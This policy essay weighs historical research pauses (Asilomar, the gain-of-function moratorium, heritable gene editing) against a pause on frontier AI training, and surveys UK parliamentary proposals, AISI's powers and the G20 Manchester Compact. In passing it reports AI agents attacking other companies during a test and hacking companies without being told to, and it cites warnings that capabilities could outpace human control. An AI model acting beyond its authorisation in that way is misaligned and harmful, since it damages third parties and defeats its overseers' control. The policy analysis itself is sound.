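The Biological Weapons Convention came into force more than 50 years ago, and its members are still discussing how to verify compliance. NTI's *Risky Business* lists compliance and verification among the subjects on which a working group should report to a review conference in 2027. The group's next session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

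### Biologists halt their own experiments

The episode most like the 2023 open letter began at Stanford in the early 1970s, when the biochemist Paul Berg was joining genes from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. A colleague warned him that genes from a tumour virus could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and endanger laboratory staff. Berg could not rule this out, so he put off further experiments.

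In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop some of this work until an international conference could assess the risks. The halt covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, with lawyers and journalists present. They decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines.

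The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976. They matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The safest experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while the most dangerous needed airlocks and protective clothing. Some also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law on the subject, but NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules.

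The halt lasted about seven months, close to the six that the open letter asked for. Scientists used the time to agree on safety rules, as the letter's signatories hoped AI companies would. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that every laboratory observed the halt. He thinks the public trusted the process because the warning came from the scientists who most wanted to do the experiments. By contrast, most of the prominent people who signed the AI letter in 2023 were asking others to stop their work.

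Berg doubts that the same approach would work on later controversies, which often involve "economic self-interest" as well as deep ethical disagreements. Controversies over commercialisation did begin in the 1970s, as Yi (2025) discusses in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. But the biotechnology industry did not yet exist, so few people would have lost income during a seven-month halt. A pause in AI training would affect companies that already have customers, investors and enormous computing bills.

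Berg's statement that everyone complied can only apply to laboratories that outsiders could see. The Soviet Union was setting up its secret programme in the same years, and one of its aims was to genetically engineer germs that antibiotics could not kill. No one at Asilomar could have known what the Soviet scientists were doing.

Biologists have since carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. Critics of a pause can fairly say that the halt guarded against a danger that turned out to be very small. But nobody had the evidence to know that in 1974, and the halt had few drawbacks.

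### A government stops paying

In 2011 researchers in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu more contagious in ferrets, which scientists use to study how a disease might spread between people. This was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a germ new abilities to learn how it might become more dangerous. KFF Health News' *Federal Moratorium Lifted on Funding to Make Germs More Lethal* traces the later American pause in federal funding for such work to the argument that followed the announcement.

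On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily transmitted between mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* ended the pause on 19 December 2017, when officials introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

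This unilateral pause lasted more than three years. The United States could accept it because a foreign laboratory that continued the work would have made little money from it and gained little power over the United States. Officials could also tell which experiments they were stopping, because researchers had to describe them when they applied for funds.

The U.S. government has since gone further. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, prohibits federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Universities that receive federal life sciences money must also report any such research that others pay for, and can lose access to federal life sciences money for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report it. But the policy concedes in a footnote that only further legislation could stop all such research by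 American organisations. It also generally does not restrict purely computational research.

Withholding government funding is a powerful way to stop university research, but private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI. To stop an AI company, the US government would have to use its power over chips and exports, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, or pass a law.

### Gene-edited babies

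Scientists in many countries have avoided making changes to human embryos that later generations would inherit. But in November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had used CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA, on embryos that became twin girls. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) treats human genetic modification as a strong counterexample to the idea that countries must race. It could make a country more competitive, yet governments have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement to hold back. China also imprisoned one of its own researchers for going too far, which shows that it will sometimes punish such work.

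The case is weaker as a model for AI. Outsiders learned of the breach only after the girls had been born, and nobody can rule out that other clinics have tried. The competitive gain is also distant, because an edited embryo takes about two decades to become an adult worker, whereas a company can sell a new AI model within weeks of finishing it.

### What the surviving records leave out

Katja Grace lists many other technologies that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Her vaccine example also shows how much harm excessive caution can do.

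Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says that many need much more analysis. The stranger ones include radiological "death dust" weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and an early version of the internet, which a Soviet committee stopped. Another is a ten-year programme to build machines that think, which the Pentagon's research agency ended in the early 1990s.

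Some of his examples will probably not hold up to scrutiny. He attributes the decline of electric cars after the 1900s partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine. But batteries competed poorly with petrol engines until recently, so engineering may explain most of the decline. If so, the example is little evidence that people would abandon a technology that works.

Any such list is also a biased sample. Maas points out that historians forget the weapons that governments planned but never built. People then assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, which makes restraint look rarer than it was.

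Failed proposals are often forgotten too. In May 1955 the Soviet Union offered a ban on nuclear tests as part of a plan that would have closed every foreign military base, which Washington was certain to refuse. Few people now count that as a failed moratorium, and there must be many others. Undiscovered cheating also makes restraint look more successful than it is. In 1988, before Soviet cheating was widely known, the Biological Weapons Convention would have looked like a success to most of the public. So nobody can calculate how often restraint works by counting the known cases.

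The economist Matt Clancy gives arguments for and against the idea that technologies are inevitable. Chance and early leads can determine which inventions succeed, but inventors may also reach the same useful ideas by several routes. A pause could be feasible in either case, because people can delay a technology even if they cannot prevent it.

### How frontier training compares

The table compares the main cases with frontier AI. The entries for value and detection are rough judgements.

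| Case | Actors | Commercial value | Military value | Ease of detection | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Three governments | Very low | Very high | High in the air, lower underground | 2 years 10 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Three governments at first, 124 parties later | Very low | High, but underground tests were a substitute | High | Still in force |
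| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Many governments | Low for weapons, high for the underlying biology | Disputed | Very low | Still in force, but secretly broken until 1992 |
| Recombinant DNA halt, 1974 | A small scientific field | Low at the time, high later | Low in open research | Fairly high in open research | About 7 months |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | One government, 21 projects | Low | Low | High for funded projects | 3 years 2 months |
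| Restraint on heritable gene editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Possibly high | Low | Low | Continuing, with a breach in 2018 |
| Frontier AI training | A few companies in two leading countries | Very high | Very high | High for large sites, low for algorithms | No general pause so far |

Few organisations can train frontier models, and they need large buildings that others can see. Both features helped in the more successful cases. But a small number of parties is not enough, since the test moratorium had only three and still collapsed.

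In other ways AI looks more like the failures. Frontier AI offers both profits and military power. Nuclear tests had military value but no consumer market, while recombinant DNA promised future profits but the researchers working on it openly were not competing for military power. A trained model is also a file, so a thief or a customer with the right access can copy all of it.

In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas accepts that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. He notes that some abandoned technologies would have taken many years to develop and earned nothing along the way, so their backers could easily lose patience. Others belonged to a single institution that could cancel them. AI companies earn money from each model while they develop the next, and if one gives up, its competitors can take its customers.

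The agreements that lasted usually asked governments to give up something they could replace or did not badly want. The superpowers accepted the 1963 test ban treaty because they could go on testing underground. An AI pause could similarly let companies keep selling and improving their existing models. This would make the pause easier to accept, but it would also let more of the dangerous progress continue.

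The precedents are more encouraging for short halts. The recombinant DNA halt and the gain-of-function pause each gave people time to write new rules, and research resumed once the rules were ready. The test moratorium depended on a permanent treaty that negotiators could not finish, and it ended with a rapid series of tests. A six-month AI pause with a clear task would be about as long as the recombinant DNA halt. The AI Futures Project's proposed pause from 2035 to 2040 would be longer than any of these three, and the United States and China would have much more to gain by breaking it than the biologists did by breaking theirs.

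## What the UK Parliament has proposed, and what the UK could do alone

When Britain joined the moratorium on nuclear tests in 1958, it was one of only three countries with nuclear weapons. Britain has no comparable position in AI. The leading developers are American, their closest foreign competitors are Chinese, and London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. Even so, MPs and peers have pressed ministers for binding rules since late 2025, and some want a ban on superintelligence. By early December 2026 the government had rejected the ban, set no date for an AI bill and said that international principles should come first.

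### Two debates and a campaign

On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, the MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where MPs can question ministers but cannot pass laws. According to the transcript published by Westminster Brief, he complained that "a sandwich has more regulation than AI companies" and asked for an AI bill with support from all parties. He said that if the United States and China race to build the strongest systems, Britain should make sure the technology stays safe and under human control. He did not explain why either country would accept Britain in that role.

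Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said in the debate that the technology secretary had assured the committee a week earlier that she would legislate wherever AI created a need for it, but had not committed to an AI bill.

Ministers explained their reasons in a Lords debate on 8 January 2026. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, prevent anyone from developing it on British soil, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. Lord Goldsmith asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, like nuclear power plants. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservative front bench, doubted that national rules could work alone, because the hardware, data, energy and skills behind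 any major AI system come from many countries. He said that for some nations and companies, the incentives to move fast outweigh the incentives to be safe.

Lord Leong replied for the government that "most AI should be regulated at the point of use". Under this approach, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans must follow data protection and equality law, and existing regulators enforce those laws. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this let developers of general-purpose AI avoid regulation. Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate, and that one bill covering everything would be very difficult to write.

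A rule that applies only when a model is used cannot stop a training run, because nobody is using the model yet. It also would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking other companies during a test in July 2026. The government's policy at the start of the year therefore did not allow for any pause, whatever other countries did.

By then more than 100 parliamentarians had joined a campaign by the group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In a briefing, ControlAI proposes turning the AI Security Institute (AISI) into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. Binding rules are a much smaller demand than a ban on superintelligence, and a politician can easily support one without the other. Labour had promised binding rules on the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election.

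The debates are better evidence of political concern than of the size of the danger. ControlAI helped Fairfax prepare his speech, at least one other peer thanked it for briefings, and Mohamed thanked two members of PauseAI. Many speakers quoted the same few scientists and company heads, so the speakers' agreement is less independent than it looks.

### A bill to prohibit superintelligence

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. Its central terms would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). "Development" covers training, "deployment" covers release to customers, and "operation" would presumably cover a system that a foreign company had trained abroad but ran on computers in Britain.

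The bill would pause what companies are doing now only if its definition of superintelligence covered current models. In Westminster Hall, Mohamed had defined superintelligence as AI that significantly exceeds the upper limit of human ability in all domains. If a court applied that definition literally, a system far better than any human at hacking and biology but mediocre at something else would be legal. To prevent the offence, a regulator would have to set the working limit much lower, as with any ban on superintelligence.

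The bill had almost no chance of becoming law without government support. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and leaves such bills a few Fridays a year, when bills from MPs who won a ballot for the best slots come first. If the debate on an earlier bill uses up the time, a single MP can block the next one by shouting "object". The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November.

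Such a bill can still force ministers to take a position. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back it, build "a coalition of the willing" and use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They make up about one in 20 members of the two Houses, enough to keep raising the issue but too few to defeat a government. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

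Ministers avoided ruling out other measures. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack and whether the government was considering statutory requirements. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee chair that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left open whether a bill was coming.

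### What the committees want to be able to stop

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses. Six days after he introduced his bill, the committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described British law on AI as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to co-ordinate them. The committee focused mostly on existing harms, such as discrimination and sexualised deepfakes. But it also objected that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and it wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent harm. A limit on training would also need this change from regulating users to regulating developers. In its reply on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of the existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement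 on AI regulation* (2026).

The Commons committee that covers business and science examined frontier AI more directly. For its hearing on 13 October, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels of witnesses. Critics of the industry came first, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project wrote Plan A. Policy chiefs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed, and then officials, including AISI's director. The committee's report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), appeared on 18 November and identifies ten gaps in British law and policy. Five of them bear on a pause:

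- **Thresholds.** Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- **Access.** AISI has no statutory right to examine a model, so it depends on companies' goodwill.
- **Training and internal use.** Controls are insufficient on training, on containing models during tests, and on a company's own use of a model before release.
- **Evidence before release.** Developers do not have to show that a model is safe before they release it.
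- **Power to stop.** The authorities lack powers "to restrict or halt deployment".

As worded, the power to stop covers only deployment. Whoever held it could keep a finished model away from British customers or take it off the market, much as the US Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June. It would not by itself stop a company from training the model or using it to build the next one. The committee deals with training separately, as an activity that needs controls, which could range from a duty to keep records to a ban. A pause in training is not among the five broad approaches it recommends, which are targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

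AISI could not use such a power today because, as the committee points out, it is not a regulator. The committee thinks the government must decide what risk is acceptable, with advice from researchers and accountability to Parliament. So a minister, or a regulator answerable to one, would presumably give the order to stop. This has an advantage over the policies of companies such as Anthropic, which judge for themselves when their own conditions for stopping are met. Its weakness is that the minister may also be trying to persuade the same developer to build a data centre in the UK.

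The committee's most useful contribution to the debate about a pause is its attention to how companies use AI models internally. A rule on internal use could slow recursive self-improvement directly, unlike a law that applied only at release. But a regulator could enforce the rule only if the company did that work where British law applies.

### How far a British order would reach

The committee says that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". The UK has no jurisdiction over a training run in Texas or Shanghai, but it can regulate what foreign companies do on its own territory, including their offices, data centres and sales.

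| What Britain could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|
| Training in British data centres | The same training run in another country |
| Frontier research by Google DeepMind's staff in London | Research by Google's staff elsewhere, and by its rivals |
| Sales of a model to British customers | Training, internal use and sales abroad |
| Hosting of an open-weight model by British companies | Use of copies that people have already downloaded |

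Google DeepMind gives Britain more influence over Google than over any other leading developer. Parliament could forbid frontier training by anyone working in the UK, including staff who run chips abroad from London. Google would find it hard to replace such a large research group within a few months, so it would have a reason to negotiate. But frontier development would hardly slow, because in November OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The ban would put Google at a disadvantage against its rivals, and it could respond by moving the work to California. Some of the researchers would probably move there too, or join a competitor.

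Conditions on access to the British market would affect every developer, but only weakly, because Britain accounts for roughly 3% of the world economy. Suppose a developer earns 3% of its revenue in Britain, and Britain bars its products unless it pauses training everywhere for six months. If the pause would cost the developer 10% of its revenue, it would do better to leave Britain. If Britain asked only for early access to models and prompt reports of incidents, at a cost of perhaps 0.1% of revenue, the developer would do better to comply. Britain can therefore use its market to obtain testing and disclosure, but not a worldwide pause. The European Union has a much larger market, so British rules would have more force if they matched the EU's.

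Britain would also hurt itself by driving the best models away, because its defenders against cyberattacks would have to use older models while attackers kept theirs regardless. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, in which select committee chairs question the prime minister, that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions three days earlier appeared to have used AI tools. According to the transcript in the committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), officials had to take some services offline as a precaution. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

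So Britain acting alone cannot pause frontier AI, even by halting all training in the UK.

### The cost to growth and influence

Critics of strict rules go further and claim that adopting them would make Britain poorer and less influential. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee made an early version of this argument in February 2024. Its report on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, described a "multi-billion pound race" to dominate the market (House of Lords, 2024). According to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee thought the government was too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee thought that unless the government put more effort into the opportunities, Britain would fall behind its competitors, lose international influence and come to depend on foreign companies for a critical technology.

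Part of this has already happened. Leong told peers that American companies are the main providers of frontier models, and that the government aims for resilience rather than complete self-reliance. The 2024 committee looked only three years ahead, to early 2027, and wrote before AI agents had hacked companies without being told to. Its economic concern still applies. The government wants several gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in its "AI growth zones" by 2030, and developers can build elsewhere if they expect Britain to restrict what they may run.

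In *Guardrails for growth*, the committee draws on OECD estimates to say that AI could raise annual labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, worth up to £38 billion in extra output a year. If a pause delayed all of those gains by six months, Britain's yearly output would be about £6 billion to £19 billion lower than without the pause. The true loss would be much smaller, because businesses could keep adopting existing models during a pause in training, and most are still far from fully adopting them. These figures exclude the loss of research jobs and investment, which would be most at risk if Britain alone banned training.

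Many parliamentarians reject the idea that the UK must choose between safety and growth. One speaker in a Lords debate of 4 June 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), called it "a falsehood that recurs with tedious inevitability". Narayan made a milder version of the argument in evidence to the human rights inquiry, published by UK Parliament, saying that the country would capture AI's opportunities only if people trusted AI enough to adopt it. Ritchie, a policy writer, argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that if a model has to resist users' attempts to get round its safeguards, one regulator can ask the few companies that build such models to fix the problem once, rather than several regulators making overlapping demands on thousands of businesses that cannot fix it.

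Those replies work well for rules on testing, liability and release, but they don't answer the objection to a ban on training in Britain alone. Under such a ban, Britain would lose jobs without making foreign models any more trustworthy. The objection is much weaker against a coordinated pause, since developers would have no unrestricted country to move to.

### Testing as a source of influence

AISI is Britain's most distinctive asset. By January 2026 it had tested more than 30 frontier models, and its findings had influenced British policy. On 29 November it wrote to Burnham, who read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee the next day. The institute believed, though with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the transcript that Byrne, the business committee's chair, published in *Today's AI debate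 with Andy Burnham* (2026). *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

This is a striking judgement from a government body that works closely with the developers. It is a forecast, and the institute did not recommend a pause in the passages that Burnham read out. But Burnham described recursive self-improvement as a dangerous tipping point, eleven months after his party's minister in the Lords defended regulation at the point of use.

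Burnham wants independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", to check how developers manage risks. Evaluators employed by AISI would answer to the UK government and could tell other governments whether a company had stopped a training run. But until Parliament gives AISI a right of access, a company can keep them out or make them leave. The US government might also object to foreign officials working inside its most strategically important companies.

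Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. Chinese officials may doubt this, since Britain is a close American ally and AISI assesses Chinese models jointly with its American counterpart. Britain's links with AI companies could also weaken the claim. Matt Clifford, who warned MPs in 2023 that competition would shorten safety testing, has taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intends to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's policy chief for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, sits in the House of Lords.

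### The Manchester Compact

The government's main plan is an agreement among the G20 countries, which Burnham hopes to conclude at their summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for what he calls the Manchester Compact:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
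3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these limits how fast companies may develop AI. The first could if governments took it literally, because a developer would have to stop unless it could show that it would be able to control its next system. But Xi Jinping and Scott Bessent have both endorsed human control without accepting any limit on capability, so China and the United States could probably sign the same words and carry on as before.

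The business committee is asking for evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security, which sounds stronger than a compact. A convention is usually a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, whereas a compact is usually a political promise. The G20's great advantage over the Paris Call is that the United States and China are both members. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country can remove any sentence it dislikes, and President Trump would probably remove any limit on development.

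Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit. If the recent trend on Epoch AI's index continues, the best score will rise by about another 13 points by then. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Burnham has also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come before further national law. The government intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which brings data centres under tougher security rules and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but Burnham accepts that the bill does not cover the wider problem.

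A limit on training would achieve little in Britain alone, so it makes sense to wait for the G20 before setting one. Britain has less reason to wait before enacting AISI's right of access, protection for whistleblowers or compulsory incident reports. It could enact all three without slowing anyone down, and other countries could then copy a working law instead of negotiating over a list of principles.

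Britain could also prepare for a pause, though it cannot impose one. Parliament, like Congress, could pass a cap on training that would take effect only when other countries adopted equivalent caps. Ministers could require new data centres in the growth zones to install the monitoring devices that a cap would need and the shutdown mechanisms that Goldsmith asked about. The US and China are unlikely to volunteer their leading laboratories for the first large trial of the monitoring devices, and a trial in Britain would expose fewer American and Chinese secrets.

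Baroness Harding gave peers a British precedent for setting limits early. In 1984 a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not keep human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Harding said that at the time they could keep one alive for only a couple of days, so the limit stopped nobody's work, and it has lasted for 40 years. A British ban on superintelligence would similarly disrupt little work until somebody in Britain was able to build it. The comparison fails once a company gets close to building it, because longer embryo experiments never offered anyone the prospect of military power or a dominant share of the world's software market.
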